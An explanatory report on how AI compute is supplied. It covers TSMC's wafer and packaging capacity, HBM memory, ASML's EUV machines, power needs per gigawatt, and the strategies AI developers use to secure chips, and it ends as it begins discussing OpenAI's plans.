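# Chip Fabrication and Energy Investment as Strategies for AI Compute Supply

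## What AI compute needs from chip factories and power plants

AI compute is the computing capacity of the chips that train and run AI models. The industry calls these chips accelerators because they do enormous numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Companies install them in data centers by the hundred thousand, and a large site can draw as much electricity as a city. By late 2025 the five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI hardware. Nvidia accounted for about half of the units and more than 66% of the computing capacity in use.

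Leaders at most of the major AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can get. Getting more depends on semiconductor manufacturing and electric power, two industries that plan years ahead. AI developers and the cloud companies that serve them now also reserve factory output in advance, design their own chips and build power plants beside their data centers. Elon Musk's companies plan to build their own chip factory.

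### From a design to a running server

Nvidia leads in designing accelerators, while Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design their own. Designing a leading chip takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Engineers design a chip for one node, or generation of manufacturing technology, such as the 3-nanometer process that the Taiwanese company TSMC sells as N3. The factory supplies a kit of rules for its node, and the designer sends back files that describe the chip's physical layout. Moving a finished design to another company's node therefore means redoing much of the work.

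Most chip designers own no factory. They send their files to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. For advanced chips, the foundry is nearly always TSMC, which Epoch AI estimates has about 90% of the world's most advanced capacity for making logic chips (chips that calculate rather than store data). A chip factory, or fab, makes chips on wafers, which are polished silicon discs 300 millimeters across. Workers and machines coat a wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and shine light through a patterned stencil called a photomask. They develop the exposed pattern, etch away the material underneath and wash off the coating. They repeat this with other masks, for hundreds of steps in all, first to form the transistors and then to add the metal wiring that connects them.

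The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells machines that print with it. In these machines, a laser hits droplets of tin, which emit light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, and mirrors direct that light to the mask and then to the wafer. Successive layers have to line up to within about 3 nanometers. Dylan Patel is the founder of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a podcast interview from March 2026, he says that making a 3-nanometer wafer takes about 70 masks, roughly 20 of which need EUV. He estimates that one EUV machine costs $300 million to $400 million and that ASML makes about 70 a year.

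A fab's output depends on its wafer starts and its yield. Wafer starts per month, the usual measure of capacity, are the number of wafers the fab begins processing each month. Yield is the share of chips on a finished wafer that work. If a wafer holds 60 large chips and 45 pass their tests, the yield is 75%, and raising it to 90% would let the fab ship a fifth more chips without buying more machines. Epoch AI estimates from TSMC's revenue that it shipped about 400,000 3-nanometer (N3) wafers in the last quarter of 2025, or about 133,000 a month. Little of that capacity is spare. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* projects that AI will take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

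Memory comes from other companies' fabs. An accelerator can calculate only as fast as data reaches it, so designers surround the processor with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is ordinary DRAM stacked in layers and connected vertically. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. According to Patel, one stack of the newest HBM moves about 2.5 terabytes a second across roughly 13 millimeters of a chip's edge, while conventional memory in the same space moves 64 to 128 gigabytes a second. But HBM stores only a quarter to a third as many bits per area of wafer, so each gigabyte that goes into an accelerator uses wafer area that could have produced three or four gigabytes for phones and laptops.

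After testing, the processor wafer goes to a packaging line, where machines cut it into dies and mount the good ones next to the memory stacks on a shared, densely wired base layer. Almost every high-end accelerator uses CoWoS, TSMC's version of this step. Packaging has limits separate from the fab's. According to industry reports collected by Epoch AI, CoWoS capacity rose from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. A packaging failure is expensive because it can ruin a good processor and good memory together. Epoch AI assumes that a processor wafer leaves the fab about ten weeks before the finished accelerator is sold, and that packaging begins about eight weeks before the sale.

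Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta, most of them Taiwanese, then build the accelerators into servers and racks. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two meters tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Fans cannot remove that much heat from so small a space, so liquid runs through metal plates on the chips. Patel says that around 15% of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs need a repair or return after installation, though some only need to be unplugged and plugged back in.

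The racks go into data centers that belong mostly to hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud services. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Data centers get electricity from the grid, on-site generators, or both, and usually have diesel engines as backup for outages. Natural gas is the common fuel for new power plants, and only GE Vernova, Siemens and Mitsubishi make the large, efficient turbines for combined-cycle gas plants. But the power business has many more substitutes than the chip business. Patel counts over 16 manufacturers of gas-fueled generating equipment, which includes converted aircraft engines, ship engines and fuel cells.

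### Measuring power, energy and compute

People in the field usually give a data center's size in gigawatts (GW), a measure of power, which is the rate at which the site can draw electricity. Energy is power multiplied by time, measured here in gigawatt-hours (GWh). A site that draws one gigawatt for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8,760 GWh, close to the city of Seattle's annual use of about 9,000 GWh. The distinction between power and energy matters for supply because a solar farm may produce as much energy over a year as a data center uses and still deliver no power at night.

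A data center's reported gigawatts can refer to either IT power or facility power. IT power covers only the servers and network equipment. Facility power adds cooling and electrical losses, and Epoch AI finds that it is 20% to 50% higher. Patel's figures refer to IT power.

Analysts commonly measure compute in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a GPU from 2022 that performs about two quadrillion 8-bit operations a second. The unit lets analysts add up different chips; in Epoch AI's sales data, for example, one Amazon Trainium2 counts as about 0.67 of an H100. But the conversion is based only on arithmetic and leaves out memory speed and the links between chips. Patel reports that when companies serve certain large models at high speed, Blackwell GPUs outperform the H100's generation by a factor of about 20, compared with the two or three expected from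 arithmetic alone. H100-equivalents are therefore useful for comparing the rough size of sites, but rather poor for predicting how many users a site can serve.

### What one gigawatt takes

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses Amazon-owned chips at a data center in New Carlisle, Indiana. The latest estimate in Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, from October 19, 2026, is 1,037 megawatts of IT power, 818,000 H100-equivalents and a capital cost of $39.3 billion. In March the figures were 910 megawatts, 686,000 H100-equivalents and $34.5 billion. The rounded figures still in circulation (1.1 gigawatts, 700,000 H100-equivalents and $35 billion) come from those March numbers, though the 1.1 gigawatts probably includes cooling.

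Epoch AI works from satellite images, permits and company statements, and the strength of its evidence varies. The best-supported number dates from October 2025, when the chief executive of Amazon's cloud division said that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. That fits the seven buildings then in operation, which totaled 398 megawatts. The latest increase is less certain because it assumes that two more buildings started up a certain number of months after their roofs were finished, and nobody outside Amazon has confirmed it.

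Patel instead asked what the chip industry has to produce to fill a gigawatt of capacity with Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell. Together, the two sources provide a fairly complete list of what AI compute requires.

| For one gigawatt of IT power | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 510,000–600,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, or 1.1–1.3 million Trainium2 chips | Calculated from rack power and from New Carlisle |
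| 3-nanometer logic wafers | 55,000 | Patel, for Rubin |
| 5-nanometer logic wafers | 6,000 | Patel, for Rubin |
| DRAM wafers | 170,000 | Patel, for Rubin |
| EUV exposures of a whole wafer | about 2 million | Patel, for Rubin |
| EUV machines, working for one year | about 3.5 | Patel, for Rubin |
| Capital cost | $38 billion–$50 billion | New Carlisle, scaled to 1 GW; Patel |
| Electricity per year | 6,300–10,500 GWh | Calculated from Epoch AI's ranges |

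The number of accelerators a gigawatt can power depends heavily on the chip. Patel gives 120 to 140 kilowatts for a current rack, so a gigawatt powers 7,100 to 8,300 racks, or 510,000 to 600,000 GPUs at 72 per rack. Amazon's Trainium2 is smaller and draws less power, so a gigawatt powers about twice as many. Rubin racks will differ again, so dividing the wafers in the table by these GPU counts would be misleading.

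Fifty-five thousand wafers is a modest order for TSMC. It is about 4,600 wafer starts a month over a year, or about 4% of the 3-nanometer wafers that Epoch AI estimates TSMC shipped in 2025. But companies now plan in tens of gigawatts, and if each gigawatt takes 4%, ten gigawatts would take about 40% of those shipments.

Each of the 55,000 wafers needs 20 EUV exposures, or 1.1 million in all, and the other logic wafers and the memory bring the total to about 2 million. Patel assumes that a machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it can make 75 × 0.9 × 8,760, or about 590,000, exposures a year. At that rate, 2 million exposures occupy roughly three and a half machines for a year.

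The weak point in Patel's ratio is the figure of 75 wafers an hour. User nl, in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a discussion thread on the chip-industry forum SemiWiki, pointed out that ASML advertises 165 to 220 wafers an hour for its recent models. At those speeds a gigawatt would need only 1.2 to 1.5 machines. The poster, who claimed no expertise, suggested that the gap might arise because ASML's speeds are based on a certain dose of light per wafer, and a fab that uses a larger dose works more slowly. Older machines are also slower. The real number probably lies between the two estimates, and any forecast of a ceiling on AI compute based on Patel's ratio could be off by a factor of two or more.

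The money is spread very unevenly along the supply chain. At Epoch AI's median prices of $20,000 for a 3-nanometer wafer and $17,500 for a 5-nanometer one, all the logic wafers in Patel's gigawatt cost about $1.2 billion. The three and a half EUV machines cost about the same and keep working for many years afterwards. The rest of the $50 billion pays for memory, packaging, networks, buildings, electrical equipment and each company's profit. The largest profit is Nvidia's, whose margin Patel puts at over 70%. New Carlisle is cheaper per gigawatt, perhaps because Amazon fills it with its own chips and doesn't pay Nvidia's margin.

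A data center with 1 GW of servers needs 1.2 to 1.5 GW of electricity for the whole facility. Epoch AI finds that data centers draw 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, so the facility would use 6,300 to 10,500 GWh a year, a range that includes Seattle's annual electricity use.

### Why the scarcer input sets the limit

The compute a site can run is limited by either its installed chips or its available power, whichever supports less. Adding more of the other does not help. Amazon's New Carlisle site uses about 1.27 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent. If the power supply could deliver only 700 megawatts to the servers, about 550,000 H100-equivalents would run and the remaining 268,000 would be idle. If Amazon had instead received only 500,000 H100-equivalents of chips, the site would use about 630 megawatts, leaving 400 megawatts of costly electrical capacity unused.

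The ratio of chips to power can shift a little. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, the Memphis data center of Musk's company SpaceXAI, gets 1,475,000 H100-equivalents from 1,246 megawatts. That is about 50% more compute per megawatt than at New Carlisle, so a company short of power can get more compute from the same supply by using more efficient chips, if it can get them. A company short of chips can instead run more electricity through each one. Patel thinks that doubling the power per square millimeter of chip might yield 20% more performance, though it would require more elaborate cooling.

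Leaving chips idle costs far more than leaving generating equipment idle. If $50 billion of computing equipment lasts five years, each day it sits unused wastes about $27 million of its value. Generating equipment costs between $1,500 per kilowatt for an efficient combined-cycle gas plant and around $3,500 for the more expensive alternatives that Patel still considers worth buying. Supplying a facility that draws 1.3 GW would therefore take $2 billion to $4.6 billion of generating equipment, before any spare capacity. Patel also estimates that doubling the electricity price would raise the full cost of running an H100 from $1.40 an hour to about $1.50. A developer with chips on the way can therefore accept expensive, inefficient power if it comes a few months sooner.

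Spending more money cannot easily shorten a project's lead time, which is the time from the decision to build until the first useful output. At New Carlisle, almost a year and a half passed between the first clearing of land and the opening of the first seven buildings, and a fab takes longer to build than a data center. Since chips, buildings and power plants each have their own lead times, a developer has to commit to all of them well before it knows how much compute its customers will want.

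### The choices open to a developer

A developer that needs more compute can rent it, reserve future supply, finance a supplier, design its own chip, or build and own a chip factory or power plant. Most large companies do several of these at once. The options differ in how much money the developer puts at risk, how early it must commit, and whether they increase the world's supply of chips or electricity.

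Renting is the fastest option. Anthropic uses the chips at New Carlisle without owning them. In the March interview, rent was $10 billion to $13 billion a year per gigawatt, or $50 billion to $65 billion over five years. Building a gigawatt cost roughly $50 billion, plus running costs. The tenant avoids the construction risk and the upfront bill, but renting late can mean paying more. Patel knew of AI labs that had agreed to pay $2.40 an hour for H100s, for two or three years, on chips that were already about two years old and had once rented for around $2. Developers who had signed five-year contracts earlier kept their old price. Short-term renting mostly moves existing chips from one user to another, while a long contract can allow a cloud company to build new capacity.

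Buyers can reserve supply by committing money in advance, which gives them priority but leaves them owing the money even if demand for AI is lower than expected. Chip designers place orders that they cannot cancel and sometimes add a deposit. Power buyers put deposits on equipment or sign power purchase agreements, which are long-term contracts for a plant's output that they may sign before the plant exists. According to Patel, a large part of Google's capital spending in 2026 consists of deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029.

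A developer may also finance a supplier with a loan, an advance payment or an investment in its shares. Suppliers fear overbuilding, and a customer who pays for part of an expansion takes on some of that risk. Patel recounts that memory makers lost money in 2023 and put off new fabs, so they had no finished buildings for more machines when demand from AI took off. Financing works when money is the supplier's main constraint. It helps ASML much less, because ASML's mirrors come from a small group of specialists at the German company Zeiss, and more money can't train new specialists within a year.

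A developer that designs its own chip, as Google and Amazon have done, avoids paying Nvidia's margin and can fit the hardware to its models, but it doesn't add to the world's supply of wafers. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are made in the same TSMC fabs as Nvidia's GPUs and use HBM from the same three suppliers. According to Patel, Google fills some of its data centers with Nvidia GPUs because it cannot get enough TPUs made, even though TPUs would suit it better.

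Building and owning a chip factory or power plant commits the most money and can add the most supply. For electricity this is practical today, since a company can buy turbines, engines or fuel cells from many manufacturers and install them next to its servers. Starting a chip factory is harder. Patel believes a determined newcomer such as Musk could build the clean room, the dust-free hall where chips are made, in a year or two, but he doubts that anyone could develop the manufacturing process quickly, because TSMC, Intel and Samsung have spent decades learning theirs. The newcomer would also have to wait behind those three for ASML's machines.

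## How TSMC's customers compete for its capacity

The supply of accelerators depends partly on how TSMC divides its wafers among customers who together want more than it can make. In December 2026 its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the company could not offer customers a single extra wafer, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Elfogyott a TSMC szabad gyártási kapacitása* (2026), a Hungarian news report. To secure wafers, a buyer must not only pay but also get an early place in TSMC's plans and convince TSMC that the chips will actually be used.

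### From forecast to allocation

TSMC sells mostly to chip designers such as Nvidia, Apple, AMD and Broadcom. The cloud companies and AI developers that use the chips usually buy them from these designers. A designer starts working with TSMC long before it wants wafers. Wei said in January, on TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), that a customer needs two or three years to learn to make full use of an advanced node, and another year or two to ramp up production once its product is approved.

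The designer also gives TSMC forecasts of the wafers it will need over several years. TSMC can't simply add these up, because a buyer who expects rationing has a reason to ask for too much, and two designers may both be counting on the same cloud company's business. *Memory Mania* (2026), by Patel, Wang and Xie, describes how buyers of memory chips placed double and triple orders during the pandemic, and how suppliers struggled to tell panic from real demand. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in July, Wei said he believed that each customer was telling him the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth."

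TSMC checks whether demand for AI chips is real. Before setting its 2026 budget, its chief executive, C.C. Wei, spent three or four months talking to the cloud companies, asking for evidence that AI was helping their business and looking at their finances. Some cloud companies now ask TSMC for capacity directly, even when a chip designer places the order. By July TSMC was tracking the progress of data center buildings and racks to make sure its chips would not sit in a warehouse. According to *台积电法说会*, a Chinese transcript published by 张, TSMC said in October that it had begun sending its own teams to inspect construction and power supply at American data centers.

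A forecast doesn't bind the customer, so a foundry may want a firmer commitment. Under a long-term agreement, the customer typically promises to buy a certain volume over several years and owes money if it takes less. With a prepayment, the customer pays in advance and the foundry later deducts the money from its bills. TSMC discloses little about such terms, though Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia and AMD have advance purchase commitments with TSMC and the memory makers. TSMC held about $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September 2026, so it hardly needs the money, and a prepayment is probably worth more to it as proof that the customer believes its own forecast.

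Price has little effect on which customers get wafers. In June, TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026) reported that prices were expected to rise 15% in the second half of the year. That would add $3,000 to a $20,000 wafer, or $165 million to the 55,000 3-nanometer wafers that Patel says are needed for a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips. The increase is about 0.3% of the roughly $50 billion that the whole gigawatt costs. TSMC could evidently charge much more and still sell all its capacity. Wei said in July that customers could not survive sudden fourfold or fivefold increases and that TSMC wanted them to trust it.

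TSMC keeps its prices below the level that would balance supply and demand, so it has to choose which customers to serve. SemiAnalysis calls TSMC a "kingmaker" and finds that in 2026 it is giving AI chips clear priority over consumer electronics. Accelerators bring in more money per chip because they are larger and need more complex packaging, and AI accounts for most of TSMC's growth. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who said the company had become more open about using its bargaining power.

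A customer unhappy with its share of TSMC's capacity cannot switch foundries quickly. Wei says it takes about five years to adopt a foundry's technology, prepare capacity and ramp up production. He has an interest in saying so, but a designer does have to redo much of a chip to move it to another company's node, including Intel's.

### From packaging to wafers

In 2023 and 2024 the best-known shortage was in CoWoS packaging. TSMC increased its CoWoS capacity almost fivefold in the two years to the end of 2025, but demand took up nearly all of it. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity in 2025 and over 90% of its HBM by value. They used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic wafers (those made on 3- to 5-nanometer nodes).

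To get these shares, Epoch AI estimated how many chips each company sold, then used die sizes, yields and memory per chip to calculate the wafers, memory and packaging those chips required. It added Nvidia's and AMD's inventory. It then divided the totals by the world supply of each input during the months when chips sold in 2025 would have used it: 3.2–3.5 million logic wafers, 580,000–625,000 CoWoS wafers and $31.6 billion of HBM. For uncertain inputs, it repeatedly drew random values from plausible ranges and reported the median result with a 90% interval.

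Several of those inputs are estimates. Nvidia doesn't publish sales for each chip, so Epoch AI divided revenue by assumed prices. TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, so the packaging figure relies on trade reports. Epoch AI also left out any stock held by Google and Amazon, so it probably underestimates their use. These errors could change the packaging share noticeably, but they are too small to explain the gap between 12% for logic and 90% for packaging. Phone and computer makers were using the logic wafers that AI companies weren't, so AI companies could still bid for a lot of capacity that others were using.

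In October 2025 TSMC described both wafer and packaging capacity for AI as very tight, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. By January 2026 cloud companies were telling TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, that its silicon was the bottleneck. They said that they had planned their power supply five or six years earlier and that he should worry about wafers first.

The main reason for the change was that AI chip designers moved at around the same time to the 3-nanometer node, N3, which TSMC had until then used mainly for phone chips. Nvidia's Blackwell uses 4NP, a version of TSMC's 5-nanometer process, but its successor, Rubin, uses N3. So do the processor that accompanies Rubin, some of the networking chips, Google's TPU v7, and Amazon's Trainium3. AMD's recent accelerators use N3 in whole or in part.

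SemiAnalysis projects that the move to N3 will raise AI's share of N3 output from just under 60% in 2026 to 86% in 2027. These figures are consistent with Epoch AI's 12%, which covers an earlier year, a wider group of nodes and only accelerators. SemiAnalysis also counts AI servers' central processors and network chips. Both of its percentages come from its own model of orders and output, and the 2027 figure depends on phone makers moving to the newer 2-nanometer node (N2) as planned.

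Smartphone chips use the largest remaining share of N3 wafers that TSMC could redirect to AI chips. SemiAnalysis estimates this use at 437,000 wafers for 2026 and calculates how many accelerators TSMC could make by diverting some of them.

| Share of smartphone wafers diverted | N3 wafers | Extra Rubin GPUs | or extra TPU v7s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 22,000 | about 0.1 million | about 0.3 million |
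| 25% | about 109,000 | about 0.7 million | about 1.5 million |

By Patel's ratio, the larger diversion would supply enough N3 wafers for about two gigawatts of Rubin systems, though building them would also require enough HBM and packaging. SemiAnalysis expected some diversion because expensive memory was raising phone prices, and it already saw signs that phone sales in 2026 would fall by a low double-digit percentage.

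In March SemiAnalysis thought the shortage of CoWoS packaging was easing. TSMC was sizing its packaging lines to the wafers it expected to have, and other companies could do some of the work. By July, however, Wei was saying that packaging was tight enough to limit his customers' growth. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, found all three still short in September. As one shortage eased, the next one limited supply, and demand for packaging had kept growing in the meantime.

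The growing size of the packages probably made this worse. The industry measures them in reticles. One reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print in a single exposure, about 858 square millimeters. TSMC is making five-reticle packages and developing nine- and fourteen-reticle ones. Even with no waste at the edges, a 300-millimeter wafer has room for 16 of the five-reticle packages but only 5 of the fourteen-reticle ones. The number of CoWoS wafers produced each month can therefore rise much faster than the number of finished accelerators.

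### Why HBM uses so much wafer area

HBM needs roughly three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory, and SemiAnalysis expects the ratio to approach four with HBM4, the generation that arrived in 2026. HBM needs the extra capacity partly because the connections that let it move data quickly take up silicon that would otherwise store data. Each stack has a thousand or more of these connections, and HBM4 has 2,048. They run vertically through the stacked chips in tiny metal-filled holes, and the circuits that drive them also take up space.

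Stacking also wastes good memory, because one bad layer can spoil a whole stack. Suppose, for illustration, that HBM's extra circuits double the area per bit and each layer has a 97% chance of surviving. About 78% of eight-layer stacks would work, and HBM would need 2.6 times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory. With twelve layers, only 69% would work and the ratio would be 2.9. This increase matters because Trainium3 and one version of Google's TPU v8 are both moving from eight layers to twelve. Nvidia also wants each connection in HBM4 to run at about 11 gigabits a second, and memory makers are finding it hard to reach that speed with acceptable yields.

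Each accelerator is also using more HBM. Rubin has 50% more than the original Blackwell, and SemiAnalysis expects Rubin Ultra to have about four times as much as Rubin. A drop in phone and computer sales would meet only part of this demand. SemiAnalysis calculates that a 25% drop would free ordinary memory equal to about 7% of total DRAM demand in 2026, or nearly 80% of the bits that HBM customers want this year. But if manufacturers used the same wafers for HBM, they would get only a third or a quarter as many bits, enough for perhaps 20% to 27% of HBM demand. SemiAnalysis's base case was a drop of only 10% to 15%.

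Memory makers also have less reason to switch production from ordinary memory to HBM. HBM was once much more profitable, but the shortage has raised margins on ordinary memory close to or above those on contracted HBM. HBM buyers will probably have to pay more in the 2027 contracts. Some AI developers have gone directly to memory makers, as OpenAI did with Samsung and SK Hynix.

New memory factories take years to build, and manufacturers can no longer compensate as well by shrinking memory cells to fit more on each wafer. Shrinking raised density about a hundredfold in the best decades but only doubled it over the past decade, according to Patel and colleagues. Past overbuilding has also made manufacturers wary. Companies announced roughly 50 new fabs in 1995 and 1996, and prices then fell by more than 60%. The number of significant producers has since dropped from about twenty to three or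 four.

### TPUs and Trainium against Nvidia

Google designs its TPUs with Broadcom, which turns Google's plans into a chip that can be manufactured and obtains the wafers from TSMC. Amazon's chip subsidiary, Annapurna Labs, designs its Trainium chips. Google and Amazon both compete with Nvidia for TSMC's wafers.

Google's TPU v7 was already in production on N3 in 2025, ahead of both Rubin and Trainium3, and its volume is growing sharply in 2026 because of demand from Google and from customers such as Anthropic. Fabrication of Amazon's Trainium3 wafers began in early 2026, and output is due to increase greatly in the second half. In September Chen reported that Annapurna had gained 3-nanometer capacity after Amazon sent more chip designs to production, though Nvidia and Apple still had the largest share of TSMC's advanced resources.

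TSMC's customers need different amounts of wafer capacity for each chip. SemiAnalysis's calculation for diverted phone wafers implies that one N3 wafer produces about six Rubin GPUs or about fourteen TPU v7s. Moving a wafer from Nvidia to Google would therefore more than double the number of accelerators made from it, but might not increase the amount of compute, because each TPU is a smaller chip. Nvidia can also fall back on Blackwell, which doesn't need N3 and will still outsell Rubin in 2026. Google and Amazon also have older chips on the 5-nanometer family, but their growth now depends on N3.

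TSMC also has to keep different kinds of chips in proportion, because an extra GPU is of little use without a central processor (CPU) to run beside it. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, have increased demand for the CPUs that accompany accelerators, and TSMC makes most of those too. Wei said in July that TSMC was working with customers to balance its wafers among CPUs, GPUs and custom accelerators such as TPUs.

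Google and Amazon can avoid part of the packaging queue by using Intel's EMIB packaging, though this does not increase the supply of wafers. SemiAnalysis reports that TPU and Trainium are adopting EMIB to different degrees, and Wei said he welcomed this because it would allow TSMC to sell more wafers. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* listed packaging, optical components and circuit boards as further limits on Broadcom. These could delay finished chips even when the company has the silicon.

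### What TSMC is building

TSMC spent $29.8 billion on plants and equipment in 2024 and $40.9 billion in 2025. It budgeted $52–56 billion for 2026, raised that to $60–64 billion in July, and kept the new range in October (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). TSMC has given no figure for 2027, but 张 cites an average forecast of $75 billion, with Goldman Sachs at $85 billion and UBS at $90 billion.

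In the past TSMC usually stopped adding capacity to a node once it reached its planned size. It has broken that habit for N3.

| Site | Node | Planned volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan: new fab | N3 | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona: second fab | N3 | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, Taiwan: another new fab | N3 | First half of 2028 |
| Japan: second fab | N3 | 2028 |
| Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, Taiwan | N2 | Began in late 2025; total N2 capacity to more than double in 2027 |
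| Arizona: additional fabs | N2 and newer | Timing depends on demand |

The Arizona fabs in the last row are part of a further $100 billion investment that TSMC announced in July, which brought its total plan for the state to $265 billion. Wei said the money would probably pay for four or more plants, including packaging, but gave no schedule. In October, TSMC had nearly 20 fabs under construction worldwide.

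None of the new N3 fabs will add capacity in 2026, so TSMC is getting more N3 output from its existing fabs. It is converting 5-nanometer equipment to N3 and sending some steps to fabs built for other nodes. SemiAnalysis expected this to push N3 output above 100% of official capacity in the second half of the year. TechNode put N3 capacity at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter, compared with the 133,000 a month that Epoch AI estimates TSMC shipped in late 2025. However, converting 5-nanometer lines leaves less capacity for Blackwell, which is made on them.

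TSMC does not publish a target for packaging capacity in wafers a month. It puts 10% to 20% of its capital budget, or $6 billion to $13 billion in 2026, into packaging, testing, mask making and other work combined. It is also developing packaging on rectangular panels, which waste less space than round wafers when packages are very large. In July, Wei said the technology would need about another year to mature.

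### Whether TSMC was too cautious

SemiAnalysis argues that the AI boom caught TSMC "flat-footed." The boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending didn't pass its previous peak until 2025. The company's own totals support this. It spent $167 billion from 2021 to 2025, including $101 billion in the last three years, so it averaged $33 billion a year in 2021 and 2022. It then spent only about $30 billion a year in 2023 and 2024.

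Wei argues that TSMC bears the risk of building too much capacity. Asked in January whether AI demand was real, he said he was "very nervous" too, and that careless investment would be "a big disaster to TSMC for sure." A foundry has no products of its own to make in an empty fab, and most of a fab's costs continue even when it makes no wafers. A hypothetical fab might cost $20 billion, be depreciated evenly over five years and have the capacity to make 30,000 wafers a month. Its construction and equipment would cost $4 billion a year, or about $11,000 a wafer at full capacity. At half capacity, that rises to about $22,000 a wafer before counting staff, chemicals or electricity, which is already more than the $20,000 Epoch AI assumes for the price of an N3 wafer.

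That is a good reason not to build on customers' forecasts alone, but a weaker defense of how little TSMC built. TSMC paid NT$467 billion in dividends in 2025 and still ended the year with $98 billion in cash and securities. It can move some capacity between the 7-, 5- and 3-nanometer nodes, so a fab that loses one customer need not stay empty. It has also lately underestimated its revenue growth. In January it expected 2026 revenue to grow by close to 30%, and by October it expected 44%.

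The criticism is fairer for 2024 than for 2023. At first the visible shortage was in packaging, which TSMC expanded quickly. But TSMC works with customers at least two or three years ahead, so by 2024 it should have had a good idea that several large AI chips would use N3 in 2026, though it could not have known how many wafers they would need. Customers could have reduced that uncertainty by agreeing to pay for capacity they didn't use. For a cloud company spending $50 billion per gigawatt, the cost of that commitment would have been modest.

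The shortage has helped TSMC's profits. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after manufacturing costs, rose from 59.9% in 2025 to 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, partly because its fabs ran closer to full capacity. But long shortages encourage rivals, and Wei said in October that TSMC did not intend to leave business for others.

### The machines TSMC cannot get

TSMC's spending can now rise faster than its supply of machines. In late 2025 it projected how much equipment it would need for 2026. Its needs had grown to 1.5 times that projection by the end of March and 1.9 times by July, senior executive Cliff Hou said in a September talk covered by Tom's Hardware's *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months*. Over roughly the same period, TSMC's 2026 budget rose by only about 15%. One likely explanation is that much of the extra equipment will arrive, and TSMC will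 pay for it, after 2026.

TSMC's public account of the problem changed during the year. In June, Wei acknowledged that advanced equipment was in short supply and said the toolmakers blamed component shortages (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). In July, finance chief Wendell Huang said he foresaw no bottlenecks in TSMC's expansion plans. By December, Wei was blaming the toolmakers for the lack of wafers, in front of the chief executives of ASML, Lam Research and Applied Materials (Shilov, 2026, *'Remember his face'*).

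Toolmakers have long order books. ASML ended 2025 with €38.8 billion of unfilled orders, and in October 2026 it said its planned supply would fall short of customers' needs in both 2027 and 2028, according to HardverFokusz.hu. But TSMC bears some of the responsibility for the shortage. A toolmaker that planned around TSMC's forecast from late 2025 could hardly deliver nearly twice as much a few months later, especially since its own suppliers, such as the mirror maker Zeiss, take years to expand.

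ASML's output limits how quickly the whole industry can add capacity. At Patel's figures of 70 EUV machines a year and 3.5 machines per gigawatt, one year's machines could support production of another 20 gigawatts of accelerators annually if they all went to AI. At the speeds ASML advertises, the same number of machines would support 47 to 58 gigawatts. The real addition is smaller than either figure, because phone chips and ordinary memory need EUV too, and Samsung, Intel and the memory makers also buy ASML's machines. TSMC doesn't plan to use ASML's more expensive High-NA machines until 2030, so it will depend on the standard ones until then. An analyst on TSMC's July call noted that ASML had just announced an expansion of EUV capacity for 2028, the second of the two years in which ASML now expects to fall short.

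## How OpenAI and Anthropic secure chips without owning a factory

OpenAI and Anthropic need enormous numbers of accelerators, but neither owns a chip factory. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first tried to get more factories built. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that he wanted $5 trillion to $7 trillion for OpenAI, investors, chipmakers and power suppliers to build foundries together (Fortune, 2024). GZERO Media reported that Altman hoped to raise the money in the Middle East and have TSMC build and run the plants.

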